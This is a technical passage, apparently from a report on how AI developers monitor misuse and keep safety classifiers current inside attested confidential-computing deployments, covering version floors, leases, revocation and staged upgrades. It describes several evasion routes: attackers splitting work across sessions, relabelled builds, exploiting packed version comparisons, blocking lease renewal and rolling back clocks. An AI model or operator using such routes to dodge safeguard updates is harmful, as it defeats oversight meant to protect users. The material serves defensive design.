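Three recent systems show where two large developers have placed some of their safeguards. Two of the systems look for misuse across many requests, which a classifier reading one exchange at a time cannot do. These monitors mostly raise an alarm afterwards instead of blocking a request, but they can change as often as classifiers do, and someone has to host and operate them.

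With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' prompts and replies for 30 days. Attackers can split an operation across several sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. Many companies in regulated industries could not accept the retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (1 September 2026) describes an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage under the customer's encryption keys. EFS entered public beta on 23 November, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

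The monitoring software scans those stored records. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports from an interview with Anthropic's Jon Turow that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans. When a scan finds a possible attack, the customer receives the details and Anthropic receives an alert without the underlying data. The customer's report, called a Safety Case, gives a category of harm, a status and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team then reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

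EFS is therefore closest to the developer's service, except that on a partner's cloud the partner runs it. Anthropic's announcement does not mention attestation or explain how a customer could confirm which version of the monitoring software scanned its records. Wells Fargo's security chief, one of the customers quoted, says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." That arrangement suits a bank that wants Anthropic to catch stolen passwords and runaway agents, but it would be less reassuring where the customer might want the monitoring to fail.

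The announcement also leaves out how far back the monitoring looks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that an attacker could spread the work over a longer period than the software examines. Metz later reported that customers still have to keep the records for 30 days, so the monitoring can look back no further than that unless they keep them longer. Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that on the company's own platform EFS covers requests made through the main programming interface, the Messages API, but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents.

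OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026). Customers can keep the content on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Customers who disagree with an alert can investigate it in their own records and choose what to show OpenAI.

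The preview describes who can see the content but does not specify whose machines run the automated checks or whether those machines attest. OpenAI left the technical account to a white paper planned for September, which its developer documentation now cites. That documentation, *Your data*, also shows that OpenAI can change the arrangement for a single customer by declaring a model ineligible for zero retention after written notice. Under one option, OpenAI then stores that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which automated systems can examine but staff normally cannot. Under another, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that OpenAI's classifiers have flagged.

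These changes take effect through a contract and an account setting. OpenAI can tighten its monitoring of a customer within days, because it runs the service and does not need the customer to approve a new measurement. A developer whose model runs in a government's data centre would need the government's cooperation to do the same.

Private Inference is the closest of the three to an attested deployment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that the company had begun testing it with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a service that protects prompts and replies inside "attested confidential environments", so that in theory OpenAI's own engineers cannot read them during processing. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI has given no general release date. A day after the announcement, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*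 reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works technically or which customers were testing it.

Faisal's account does not cover where the safety classifiers run. If OpenAI's ordinary servers cannot access the text, the classifier that reads it must run inside the attested environment or another one that the first can trust. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safety guardrails.

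Putting a classifier inside that environment would bring back the update problem, with the parties in different roles. OpenAI owns the model and runs the machines, so it can install build 42 at any time and doesn't want to keep build 41, while the customers check what is running. If they pin exact hashes, each new classifier could cut them off until they approve it, as happens to Hermes users. If they accept whatever OpenAI releases, they have to trust OpenAI not to add a component that copies their prompts elsewhere. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says more generally that users of confidential AI services still have to trust the abuse-monitoring systems as well as the hardware manufacturer. A public log of every release, like the one NEAR AI keeps, would let customers accept updates at once and examine them afterwards.

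## Minimum-version rules

Exact matching requires someone to approve a new hash for every release. A minimum-version rule instead accepts any build that a trusted party has signed and that has a high enough version number. Chip makers already use such rules to refuse firmware with known flaws, and Microsoft and Google offer forms of them for software that customers run in their clouds. In the hypothetical data centre, the rule would let build 42 load on the day the developer releases it, and a single policy change would then block build 41.

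### The acceptance test

The rule depends on a number that the developer signs together with the build. This is normally a security version number (SVN), which goes up only when a release fixes a security fault. The policy contains a set K of accepted signing keys, a product name P and a version floor F, the lowest SVN that it still accepts. For a build with signing key k, product name p and SVN v, the test is:

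accept if and only if k ∈ K and p = P and v ≥ F

Suppose build 41 has SVN 7. Build 42 blocks the new jailbreak, so the developer gives it SVN 8. Build 43 only reduces false positives, so it keeps SVN 8.

| Build | Signed by | SVN | Floor at 7 | Floor at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, with the known hole | Developer | 7 | Accepted | Refused |
| 42, which closes the hole | Developer | 8 | Accepted | Accepted |
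| 43, which blocks fewer harmless requests | Developer | 8 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 41, altered and relabelled | Operator | 99 | Refused | Refused |

With the minimum version set to 7, build 42 passes immediately, without anyone adding its hash to a list. Build 41 also passes until someone authorized raises the minimum to 8. Even after that, a machine already running build 41 keeps its key for a while.

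A minimum-version rule has to check the signer and product name as well as the security version number (SVN). Anyone can write 99 in a version field, but an altered build still fails because of its signature. The product name is needed because a developer may use one key for several products. Without that check, the developer's loader at SVN 12 could satisfy a minimum version meant for the classifier.

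On AMD hardware, the signed ID block can contain a security version number (SVN) for the image. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, explains that the Secure Processor copies the SVN into the attestation report beside the hash of the signer's key. The Verifier can then check the minimum version without a list of launch digests. An operator could sign its own ID block, so the Verifier has to check the SVN and the key hash together. Glaze (2024), in *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report*, keeps the two in a single record for this reason.

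If the classifier is a data file, the ID block covers only the loader. The signed manifest would then carry the safeguard build's SVN, and the loader would write it to the log beside the manifest's hash. The loader could also enforce a minimum SVN by refusing to use older builds. But if that minimum is written into the loader's code, raising it requires changing the loader.

A minimum-version rule requires more trust than exact matching. With a hash, the customer approves one set of files that people could examine beforehand, but with the rule, the customer approves everything the signer will ever release. A customer worried that a classifier might report back to the developer cannot inspect build 43 before it runs. Edgeless Systems designed Contrast to avoid this reliance on a signer. The customer can limit the risk by also setting a maximum version, but then every security fix above the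 maximum needs approval again.

### Security versions and release numbers

An ordinary release number identifies a build. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft standard format in which vendors can publish reference values, has separate fields for the version and the security version number (SVN). The version typically changes with every update, while the SVN typically changes only with security-relevant ones. Version strings often have no reliable order, so a Verifier can generally test them only for equality. SVNs are whole numbers that must never decrease.

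The IETF draft also distinguishes a build's SVN from the minimum SVN. A build with an SVN below the newest may still be safe enough to use, and only a build below the minimum counts as unsafe for normal use. A developer can therefore raise the SVN and the minimum separately, even weeks apart.

A plain SVN of 8 as a reference value means exactly 8, while a minimum SVN of 8 means 8 or above. The only difference in the file is the tag, 552 for the plain number and 553 for the minimum. If the policy writer uses 552 by mistake, builds 42 and 43 will still load normally, and the error will go unnoticed until a developer ships the next urgent fix with SVN 9 and the Verifier refuses it.

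A minimum release number can reject an old build that has been repaired. Suppose one site cannot install build 42 yet, so the developer sends it build 41.1, the old classifier with a stricter threshold that stops the jailbreak. Build 41.1 would fail a minimum release number of 42. But both builds stop the jailbreak, so both have security version number (SVN) 8 and would pass a minimum SVN of 8.

If the developer raised the SVN with every release, operators could no longer tell from the number which updates they can safely skip, though the developer could still set the floor at the first build that contains the fix. If the floor also rose with every release, operators would have to install every build, including those they had not tested and those that block more of their users' legitimate work. They also could not roll back. If build 43 crashed under load and the floor had already passed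 build 42, the site would have to stay offline until the developer reissued the old code under a new number.

Raising the SVN too rarely is also risky, since a jailbreak that seemed minor when it was fixed can become serious later. Suppose build 42 quietly fixed such a jailbreak, but the developer left the SVN at 7, the same as build 41's. If the technique then becomes public, no minimum SVN can exclude build 41 without also excluding build 42. The developer has to sign build 42 again with a higher SVN. On AMD hardware this requires a new ID block and a restart, although the software and its launch digest stay the same.

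A developer might therefore raise the SVN for every jailbreak fix, however minor, and raise the floor only when the severity warrants it. The site could still wait to update, and the developer could cut off the old build later without signing anything again.

### AMD's current, committed and reported versions

AMD applies minimum versions to the firmware beneath the virtual machine, which the operator installs. The report covers the Secure Processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode (low-level instructions that the manufacturer can update). Each of these has an SVN or a patch level. Powell describes three versions that the system tracks for them:

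- The current version is what the processor is running.
- The committed version is the oldest one to which the operator can still return.
- The reported version is the one that the hypervisor chooses to show to virtual machines.

They always satisfy:

reported ≤ committed ≤ current

Suppose a server runs SEV-SNP firmware 23, and its operator installs version 24 provisionally. The current version becomes 24 and the committed version stays at 23, so the operator can return to 23 if something breaks. When the operator commits the update, the committed version also becomes 24, and the processor will no longer accept 23. The reported version can stay at 23 until the operator decides the Verifiers are ready for 24.

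To exclude a flaw in version 23, a Verifier should apply its minimum to the committed version, because the current version shows only what is running now and the operator may still be able to downgrade it. Powell treats the current version as informational and recommends the committed version for checking whether known vulnerabilities have been fixed. The attestation report also gives the version at the virtual machine's launch, for customers who care whether it ever ran on older firmware.

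The reported version also determines the key that signs the attestation report:

signing key = derive(chip's secret, bootloader SVN, operating system SVN, SEV-SNP firmware SVN, microcode level)

AMD certifies the public half of each such key, which it calls a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. If any input changes, the key changes, and the Verifier needs a different certificate. An operator therefore cannot change the version number in a signed report from 23 to 24, because the signature would not match the certificate for 24. The scheme fails if an attacker extracts the chip's secret, as researchers have done with AMD's Milan processors.

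Holding the reported version down gives everyone time to prepare for the new key, which matters because the customer does not control the timing. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that updates to the Secure Processor's firmware can happen at any time. After an update, a policy that required one exact firmware version could start refusing a healthy machine, while a policy that set a minimum version would keep accepting it.

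### Comparing several components

Google Cloud, for example, has published minimum versions in its *Security bulletins*. On 3 February 2025 it announced a flaw in AMD processors that let an attacker with full control of a physical server compromise protected virtual machines. Google had already installed the fixes, but it gave customers who wanted to check for themselves the minimum values for their attestation reports: bootloader 4, SEV-SNP firmware 24 and microcode 219.

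A Verifier has to apply these as three separate tests:

accept if and only if bootloader ≥ 4 and firmware ≥ 24 and microcode ≥ 219

Combining the component versions into a single number can give the wrong answer, even though the AMD report packs them into one 64-bit field with one byte for each. The following example uses only three bytes, with the microcode in the most significant position, so the combined value is microcode × 65,536 + firmware × 256 + bootloader.

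| Machine | Bootloader | Firmware | Microcode | Combined value | Meets all three minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the minimum | 4 | 24 | 219 | 14,358,532 | Yes |
| Newer microcode, old firmware | 4 | 23 | 220 | 14,423,812 | No |

The second machine lacks the firmware fix but has the larger combined value, so a Verifier that compares only these values would accept it. An operator could exploit this by updating the component with the most weight in the combined value and leaving a vulnerable one in place. Neither machine is newer in every component, so no ordered list can rank them correctly for every purpose.

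In an August 2024 draft, Glaze, who works at Google, warned that "lexicographic ordering is vulnerable to downgrade attacks" and required whoever publishes reference values to give an overall minimum for the combination. Lexicographic ordering compares the first component and looks at the next only if the first is equal. Yet the same draft stored the components as one SVN and told Verifiers to use the ordinary SVN comparison, which treats them as one large number. Glaze's December version kept the single number. Glaze (2025), *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT*, gave each of the eight bytes its own SVN in the rules for translating a report, although an earlier list in the same draft still shows one number. These are working drafts, and an engineer who followed an older one could introduce the flaw Glaze warned about.

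If the parts of a safeguard build had separate version numbers, a site might install a fix for the prompt classifier but miss a fix for the reply classifier that came in another release. The simplest solution is a single security version number (SVN) for the whole build, which the developer raises when any part gets a security fix.

Floors also shorten the Verifier's list of reference values. The partner's cloud in the earlier example needed at least nine for its firmware, GPU drivers and safeguard builds. With signed version numbers, the policy needs three floors, and new releases don't add more.

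### Intel's recovery process and grace periods

For this comparison, Intel publishes a table in which each row gives a minimum version for every component and a status for machines that meet it. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Deshpande, Draper and colleagues, 2025) extends CoRIM so that reference values can match evidence by range as well as exactly. A later IETF draft of the profile has separate fields for the components' SVNs, the status and an evaluation number.

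Intel calls the process after a vulnerability TCB recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software on which the machine's security depends. For TDX, recovery goes roughly as follows:

1. Intel issues fixed microcode, or a fixed version of the module that manages protected virtual machines, and raises the SVN of the component it changed.
2. The operator installs the fix on each server, which may require a restart.
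3. Intel publishes a new signed table with a higher evaluation number. Machines without the fix now fall into a row with a worse status, such as out of date.
4. The Verifier checks a machine's evidence against the table. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, describe Intel's own verification service doing this for a Google product. It also checks the certificates behind the machine's signing key and whether anyone has revoked that key.
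5. The party that holds the secret decides whether to release it to a machine with that status.

Operators need time for step 2, so Intel has offered the new table early on request and made it the default some weeks later. As a result, a Verifier using the early table can report a server as out of date on the same day that one using the default table still passes it. Customers can add their own delay by accepting an out-of-date status for a limited period.

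A grace period is the time during which a Verifier still accepts the old version after a new floor has been announced. If the announcement comes at time T and the grace period lasts G, the version test becomes:

accept if v ≥ new floor, or if v ≥ old floor and the time is before T + G

Suppose the developer releases build 42 on 1 July, announces a floor of 8 that day, and allows a 14-day grace period. Build 41 passes until 15 July and fails afterwards. The Verifier must use a clock that the operator cannot set, since an operator who could turn it back could extend the grace period indefinitely.

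The right length for the grace period depends on who knows about the flaw. Exploiting a firmware vulnerability often requires control of the physical server, but a jailbreak may need only an account and a prompt copied from a website. If a serious jailbreak is already public, every day of grace lets attackers use a known method, so the developer might allow none. If only a trusted tester has found the jailbreak, two weeks may be reasonable. Two weeks would still be too short for a trial like Anthropic's, which ran a new classifier in shadow mode for a month. An operator who wanted a trial that long would have to run it on live traffic while build 42 was already blocking, and would find false positives only after they had affected users.

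### Signed policy fragments on Azure

Microsoft applies the rule to containers in Azure's confidential container service. A security policy lists the containers that may run, much as in Contrast. The policy can import a fragment, a separate piece of policy that another party writes and signs. The developer could sign a fragment listing the classifier's container, while the operator's main policy covers everything else.

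The command-line tool described in Microsoft's *az confcom* lets whoever creates a fragment give it what Microsoft calls a "software version number" (SVN), which should increase steadily. This definition does not reserve increases for security fixes. Whoever imports the fragment can set a minimum SVN. Another option sets a minimum for the fragment that covers Azure's own infrastructure containers.

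For build 42, the developer would create a fragment containing the new container's digest, give it SVN 8 and sign it. If the main policy imports fragments from this developer at SVN 7 or above, build 42 satisfies it without a policy change. The main policy's hash in the processor's report stays the same, so the Verifier needs no new reference value.

Refusing build 41 takes more work than adding a new build. Someone has to change the import to require SVN 8, which creates a new policy with a new hash and means restarting the virtual machine. Microsoft's command reference does not explain how the running system enforces the minimum, so anyone relying on the minimum would need to test what happens when an operator supplies an old fragment.

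Azure can apply a floor to key release as well. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release Policy (SKR) Examples for Confidential Computing (ACC)* includes a policy for SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The policy releases a key only if the software has a particular signer and an SVN greater than 1, so the lowest accepted version is 2. But it also requires an exact hash of the software, so any new build fails, however high its SVN. Someone adapting the example for classifiers would have to remove the hash condition.

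### Support labels on Google's Confidential Space

Google Cloud's Confidential Space runs a customer's container on a small operating system that Google maintains. Google lets a policy refer to labels that it attaches to each operating system image and can later remove. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* define four:

| Label | Meaning | How long an image keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| LATEST | The newest image, which is also STABLE and USABLE | About one month |
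| STABLE | Google supports the image and monitors it for vulnerabilities | About six months |
| USABLE | On its own, the image still works but has no support | No limit given |
| EXPERIMENTAL | For testing preview features, never for production | Not applicable |

A data owner can write a policy that releases data only to images with the STABLE label. New images pass when Google publishes them and fail when they later lose the label, without any change to the policy. An image can currently remain STABLE after six months, but from 1 April 2027 Google will remove the label after six months, so the same policy will become stricter.

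Google Cloud recommends STABLE and advises against requiring LATEST for long-running services. If a service starts on the newest image and Google releases another while it is running, the service's image loses the LATEST label. The service then fails attestation when it next tries to renew its token, the short-lived proof that it passed. Requiring a classifier to always be the latest build would cause the same sort of outage with every release.

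Google can also remove the STABLE label early if it discovers a critical vulnerability. If the third of five releases introduces a flaw, Google can remove the label from that image and keep it on the older two. An SVN floor high enough to exclude the third release would also exclude the first two. But relying on the label makes the data owner dependent on Google's decision each time, whereas a floor in the owner's own policy changes only when the owner changes it.

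The labels also distinguish production images from debug images, which have no support label and let the operator log in with full control. Pey and colleagues, who assessed Confidential Space for Google, recommended that customers' policies explicitly check for the support label. Otherwise, a workload could run on a debug image, where the operator could steal the workload's access token.

Google's labels cover its operating system image, so they do not show which classifier a customer's container includes. A developer could use the same method for safeguard builds, but a six-month lifetime would be too long on its own. The classifiers that launched with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have kept a STABLE label until December unless someone removed it by hand, even though a replacement that blocked a known jailbreak was available on 1 July.

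### A published floor for classifiers

No AI developer appears to publish a minimum version for its safety classifiers. Anthropic announced its summer 2026 revisions with dates and descriptions of the changes, which a Verifier can't compare with attested values. Anthropic doesn't need a minimum version on its own service because it can replace the classifier for everyone at once. A partner's or government's Verifier would need the product name, the hash of the signing key, the minimum security version number (SVN) and the date the minimum takes effect.

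Google's AMD bulletin gives minimum versions in a few lines, but the other six bulletins that Google Cloud lists for its protected virtual machines don't include them. In the February 2026 bulletin on TDX, which covers six vulnerabilities, Google tells customers only that it has fixed its servers. A customer who wants to enforce the fix has to get the minimum versions from Intel.

Publishing a minimum classifier version would help attackers more than publishing a minimum firmware version does. Attackers could infer from each increase that older builds have a weakness worth looking for, and they would need only access to a site that had not yet updated to look for it. The developer could instead send the minimum version privately to the Verifiers, but customers who run their own checks would then have to obtain it under contract, and outsiders could not tell how often a partner's filter falls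 behind.

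## Withdrawing an outdated build that is already running

Raising the floor to 8 stops build 41 from starting, but it doesn't affect machines already running it. Those machines have already attested, received the key and decrypted the weights into their protected memory, so they can keep answering requests without contacting the key service again.

The sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* ends when the service begins answering requests, with no later check. Disabling the model's key also has no effect on a running server until it restarts. The expected result in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* is that decryption fails "during boot or startup".

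Changing the key doesn't help either, because a machine that has decrypted a model already has all of it. A new key can protect only data added later, as in Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), software for running a shared ledger on several protected machines. CCF's members can change the ledger's encryption key after they remove a machine, according to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*. The removed machine then cannot read later entries.

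Even with frequent attestation, a model's owner can be left with only one chance to decide whether to release the key. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service that protects an adapter, a small set of private weights that specialises a public model. The service provides fresh attestation for each new connection, so customers can check the machine before sending anything. But the software accepts the adapter's key only once, and later customers reuse the loaded model.

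The operator can stop the machine at any time. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that the operator can delete the workload, block the network or refuse to schedule the service. The developer cannot do any of this from outside, so it needs a mechanism that was in the software when the machine started.

### Leases

A lease is permission to run or hold a key that expires unless the deployment attests again. For build 41 it would work as follows:

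1. The key service releases the weights key with an expiry time, say six hours ahead.
2. Before that time, the loader sends a new attestation report that answers a fresh challenge.
3. The Verifier applies the floor in force at that moment. A machine on build 42 gets another six hours, and a machine on build 41 gets a refusal.
4. After a refusal, or if the lease expires without an answer, the loader stops taking requests, finishes those in progress, and erases the key and the decrypted weights.

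The loader has to erase the weights as well as the key, because the model no longer needs the key once it has loaded.

The developer has to write this behaviour into the measured software, and the operator has to keep a network path open to the key service. If the operator blocks the path, the lease runs out and the service stops. The software also has to prevent the operator from extending the lease by turning back the clock. The developer cannot add a lease to a copy of build 41 that is already running without one.

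Google's Confidential Space similarly limits access to data with tokens that expire, and the service has to attest again to renew them. NVIDIA's flow has no equivalent for model weights, so leases on weights are still mostly unimplemented.

The GPU driver may provide a way to make the stop harder to undo. It keeps a "ready-state" that records whether the machine has passed attestation. NVIDIA warns operators that if they set this to 0 afterwards, the driver fails to load until somebody resets the whole virtual machine. Measured software might do this deliberately when a lease lapses, though NVIDIA mentions it only as a mistake to avoid.

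### Certificates, clients and repeated checks

Services inside a site usually identify themselves to each other with certificates, and Contrast uses these to isolate old software. Its Coordinator checks each container's attestation and gives a certificate to those that pass. Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update* explains that when somebody changes the list of approved software, the Coordinator replaces the authority that signs the certificates. Containers with certificates from the new authority then refuse connections from containers with old certificates.

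The operator still has to restart every container, because the program that attests for a container exits after start-up and does not fetch new certificates. Without restarts, the old containers continue to trust each other, and build 41 keeps working among them until its certificate expires. Edgeless Systems' *Service mesh* describes a long-lived root certificate above the authority that the Coordinator replaces. An outside client that trusts the root would presumably accept build 41 until expiry, while one that trusts only the new authority would refuse it.

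Clients can also do the check themselves. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service, Model Vault Encrypted, whose client examines an attestation result before sending any data and refuses to connect to altered software. If every client required SVN 8, build 41 would lose its users immediately, whatever the operator wanted. This kind of check protects customers from the operator, but it does little to protect the developer from a customer who wants to use the jailbreak, because that customer can write a client without the check.

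Refusing outdated builds works better when the machines are peers in a network. In the payment network MobileCoin, each machine rejects any peer whose measurement differs from its own, according to MobileCoin's *Upgrading the Enclave*, so an operator that keeps old software drops out of the network. A government data centre running a model by itself has no peers to cut it off.

The developer could also send a fresh challenge every hour and check the reply. Unless a refusal has some consequence, the developer only learns that build 41 is still running. An operator can block the challenge, and the developer cannot easily distinguish this from a network fault, so it has to fall back on the contract.

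The hardware determines what a repeated report can show. On AMD's chips, it repeats the values fixed at launch, which don't cover a classifier loaded later. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, list continuous measurement of long-running jobs such as LLM inference as an open challenge, partly because some TEEs have no runtime registers.

### Draining requests

Whichever mechanism ends build 41, some users will be in the middle of a reply. In an orderly drain, the machine finishes those replies while new requests go to another machine. The operator normally arranges this because it runs the load balancer. If the operator does nothing, the loader can refuse new requests, but users will see errors unless another machine can take over.

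The loader also needs a time limit. A chat reply may take a minute, but an agent on a long task can hold a session open for hours, and an attacker would have reason to do the same. At the limit, the loader cuts off whatever is still running.

### What each kind of revocation disables

To refuse build 41 at its next attestation, the developer withdraws its reference value, either by deleting its hash or by raising the minimum accepted version. Revoking a signing key or a hardware certificate would also block build 41, but would disable much more.

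| What someone withdraws | Who can do it | What the Verifier then refuses | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value, or SVNs below a floor | Whoever writes the appraisal policy | Build 41 | Any other build below the floor |
| The key that signs safeguard builds | Whoever lists the accepted keys | Every build signed with that key | Builds 42 and 43, and other products signed with it, until the developer signs them again |
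| One chip's certificate | The hardware vendor | Every report that relies on it | Every other attested workload on that chip |
| The certificate for a processor line | The hardware vendor | Every report from that line | Attested workloads in every data centre that uses it |

Revoking a signing key makes sense if somebody has stolen it, because the thief could sign an altered classifier with any SVN. The Verifier's software also has to allow the key's removal. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* describes a product that releases secrets to attested containers and comes with a list of the keys Microsoft uses to sign Azure's ID blocks. Customers can add keys with a command, but these do not replace the ones that came with the product.

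A hardware certificate authenticates the chip, so revoking one is the wrong response to a jailbreak. AMD publishes a revocation list for each processor line, and Anjuna's software checks every report against it. Some certificates cover many devices. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that, since Android 8.0, manufacturers have had to install a "batch" attestation key from Google on each phone. Revoking a batch key would disqualify every phone that shares it, including phones with nothing wrong with them.

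These changes take effect only when a machine next attests. Without leases, a machine that started last month could keep serving build 41 even after the Verifier began refusing it.

### How long build 41 can survive

The longest survival depends on three delays:

- P, the policy refresh interval, is the longest time the Verifier may go on using its old copy of the policy.
- L is the length of a lease.
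- D is the drain limit.

Suppose the developer raises the floor at time 0. The Verifier may not apply the new floor until P. In the worst case, build 41 renews its lease just before then, which lets it run until P + L. Requests already in progress can take another D. So:

longest survival = P + L + D

P can be hard to determine because several services may keep copies of the policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee, open-source verification software in which one service holds the reference values, a second compares the evidence with them, and a third releases the key.

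If there is a grace period G, build 41 can renew until the later of P and G, so it can survive for at most max(P, G) + L + D. With a one-hour refresh, a 14-day grace period accounts for nearly all of that total.

Accepting old attestations can also add to the total. Cantina's *Coinbase*, a security review of attestation-checking software, found that a certificate could support valid attestations for up to an hour after it expired. The software checked the certificate as of the time the machine produced its attestation, then accepted attestations up to 60 minutes old. Cantina rated the finding informational, but a key service that accepted hour-old evidence would let build 41 survive an hour longer.

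The table applies the formula to two sites with illustrative settings, one with delays measured in hours and the other with delays measured in weeks. The last three rows add the time before the floor rises, based on two intervals in the Fable 5 episode, from launch to the government's order and from the order to the model's return.

| | Site with short delays | Site with long delays |
|---|---|---|
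| Policy refresh interval (P) | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Lease (L) | 6 hours | 14 days |
| Drain limit (D) | 30 minutes | 1 day |
| Longest survival after the floor rises | 7.5 hours | 22 days |
| Finding the jailbreak | 3 days | 3 days |
| Retraining and testing | 19 days | 19 days |
| Total from launch | 22 days and 7.5 hours | 44 days |

At the first site, the withdrawal mechanisms cause about 1 percent of the total delay. Cutting the lease from six hours to one would save five hours out of more than three weeks. At the second site, the mechanisms cause half the delay, so speeding them up would be well worthwhile.

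Both totals assume that the developer raises the floor on the day build 42 is ready. If it first ran a month-long trial in shadow mode, the totals would rise to about 52 and 74 days. They also assume that researchers found and reported the jailbreak within days. Attackers who find one first and keep it secret can use it for longer, whatever the length of the lease.

### When the Verifier cannot be reached

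Without leases, an outage at the Verifier stops machines from starting but does not affect those already running. With leases, a long enough outage stops every machine if the system fails closed, meaning that the model stops when it cannot renew its lease. A hospital that relies on the model to summarise patient records, or a ministry in the middle of an emergency, could then lose it because of a fault in another organisation's data centre. If the system fails open, the model keeps running, and the same fault leaves build 41 in service.

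On 17 October 2021, Google's SafetyNet Attestation API, which Android apps used to check phones, was signing its answers with an expired certificate. Google's *Outage* (2021) told developers that the verdicts were still trustworthy but that certificate checks would fail. An app that enforced those checks would therefore have rejected sound phones. Maintenance can also cause trouble if it involves restarting the attestation service. Contrast runs a single Coordinator by default, and Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* explains that someone must recover it by hand after a restart, unless the site runs several copies that can recover each other.

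Developers can reduce the conflict by renewing more often than the lease requires and by treating a refusal differently from no answer. Suppose the six-hour lease is renewed every hour. If the Verifier refuses build 41, the loader stops at once, so build 41 keeps running for at most 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 hours. If the Verifier does not answer, the loader continues until the lease expires, so the site can keep running through an outage of at least five hours. For the site with 14-day leases, daily renewal would cut the limit to nine days when the Verifier refuses the build, and would let the model run through an outage of 13 days. The longer limits of 7.5 hours and 22 days would then apply only when the Verifier cannot be reached, whether because of a fault or because the operator has blocked it.

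NVIDIA's acceptance tests check that a service fails closed if the Verifier or key service is down. Anjuna also fails closed when it has no current revocation list, but lets an operator suspend that check for up to one week. The software logs a warning at every attestation during the suspension, and checking resumes automatically afterward. An operator can restart the week by issuing the command again before it ends, so the limit protects more against an operator who forgets to restore the check than against one who deliberately avoids it. For safety classifiers, the developer or another party outside the operator's control should approve each extension.

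Exceptions can also arise when only the operator can fix the problem. Li and colleagues wrote a strict policy that required an up-to-date platform, but the cloud they rented reported an out-of-date status and they could not update it. They accepted that status for their experiments and recorded separately what the strict policy would have rejected.

How long a deployment may keep running with an outdated classifier should depend on who uses the service. In a hospital where a few hundred staff log in by name, a week with the old classifier may do less harm than a day without the model. A partner's cloud that sells access to the public has more potential attackers, so the case for stopping is stronger, particularly if the jailbreak has been published. Either site could keep a less capable model that needs no classifier lease to use while the main one is down.

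### Replacing build 41 in stages

Build 42 may be faulty, so the developer should withdraw build 41 only after the upgrade has succeeded. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* describes this order for CCF. Members first approve the new software's measurement while the old one remains valid. They then add three new machines to the existing three, retire the old machines one at a time, and remove the old measurement once the upgrade has succeeded. The service cannot accept changes for a few seconds while a new machine takes over as leader, but it can answer read-only requests throughout.

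Few sites have enough spare GPUs to double their machines for a large model. A site with ten machines could replace one at a time and lose a tenth of its capacity, while a site with one would have an outage unless it could load the classifier as a data file. In either case, the operator would put build 42 on part of the service, compare its crashes and refusals with those on the rest, and then install it on every machine before the developer raises the floor to 8.

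MobileCoin cannot stage an upgrade this way because machines with different measurements will not connect to each other, so its operators have to agree on a time to switch. Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines run in TEEs, planned a grace period when it retired old processors. *Upcoming Network Upgrades* told operators that old machines could keep running after one upgrade but would have to leave at the next, about 30 days later. A fixed date also prevents an operator that prefers build 41 from postponing the change by reporting one fault after another in build 42.

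If build 42 fails before the floor rises, the operator can reload build 41. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* says to "preserve rollback values" when changing the measured software, so that the old version still passes attestation. Once the floor rises, the operator can no longer reload build 41.

The developer can prepare for this by signing build 42 together with build 41.1, the tightened version of build 41 that passes the new floor. Users would see more mistaken refusals, but the site would keep running its model without reopening the vulnerability.

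Without such a build, the developer would have to lower the floor to 7, which would let every site under the same policy start build 41 again. The developer should therefore limit the exception to the affected site and give it an expiry date. NVIDIA's change-control rules require a record whenever somebody stops key release in an emergency, covering who stopped it, why, what it affected and how recovery gets approved. Lowering a floor should require the same record.

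The lower floor also has to reach the Verifier, which can take as long as it did for the higher one. A site that refreshes its policy every hour could be running build 41 again within about an hour, while one that refreshes weekly might have a broken classifier for seven days.

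## Who signs, approves and delivers an update in a partner's cloud

Raising a floor or adding a hash to a list requires authority, and in a partner's cloud at least three organisations have some claim to it. Suppose the developer licenses its model to a cloud company, the partner, which runs it on attested machines and sells access to a group of hospitals. The developer wants to close the jailbreak, the partner wants no outages, and the hospitals want to know what reads their patients' records. Build 41 of the classifier is in service, and build 42 has just finished training.

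### From the build system to a running machine

Build 42 has to pass through six steps, and different parties control them.

| Step | Who acts | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The developer | The developer's own reviewers |
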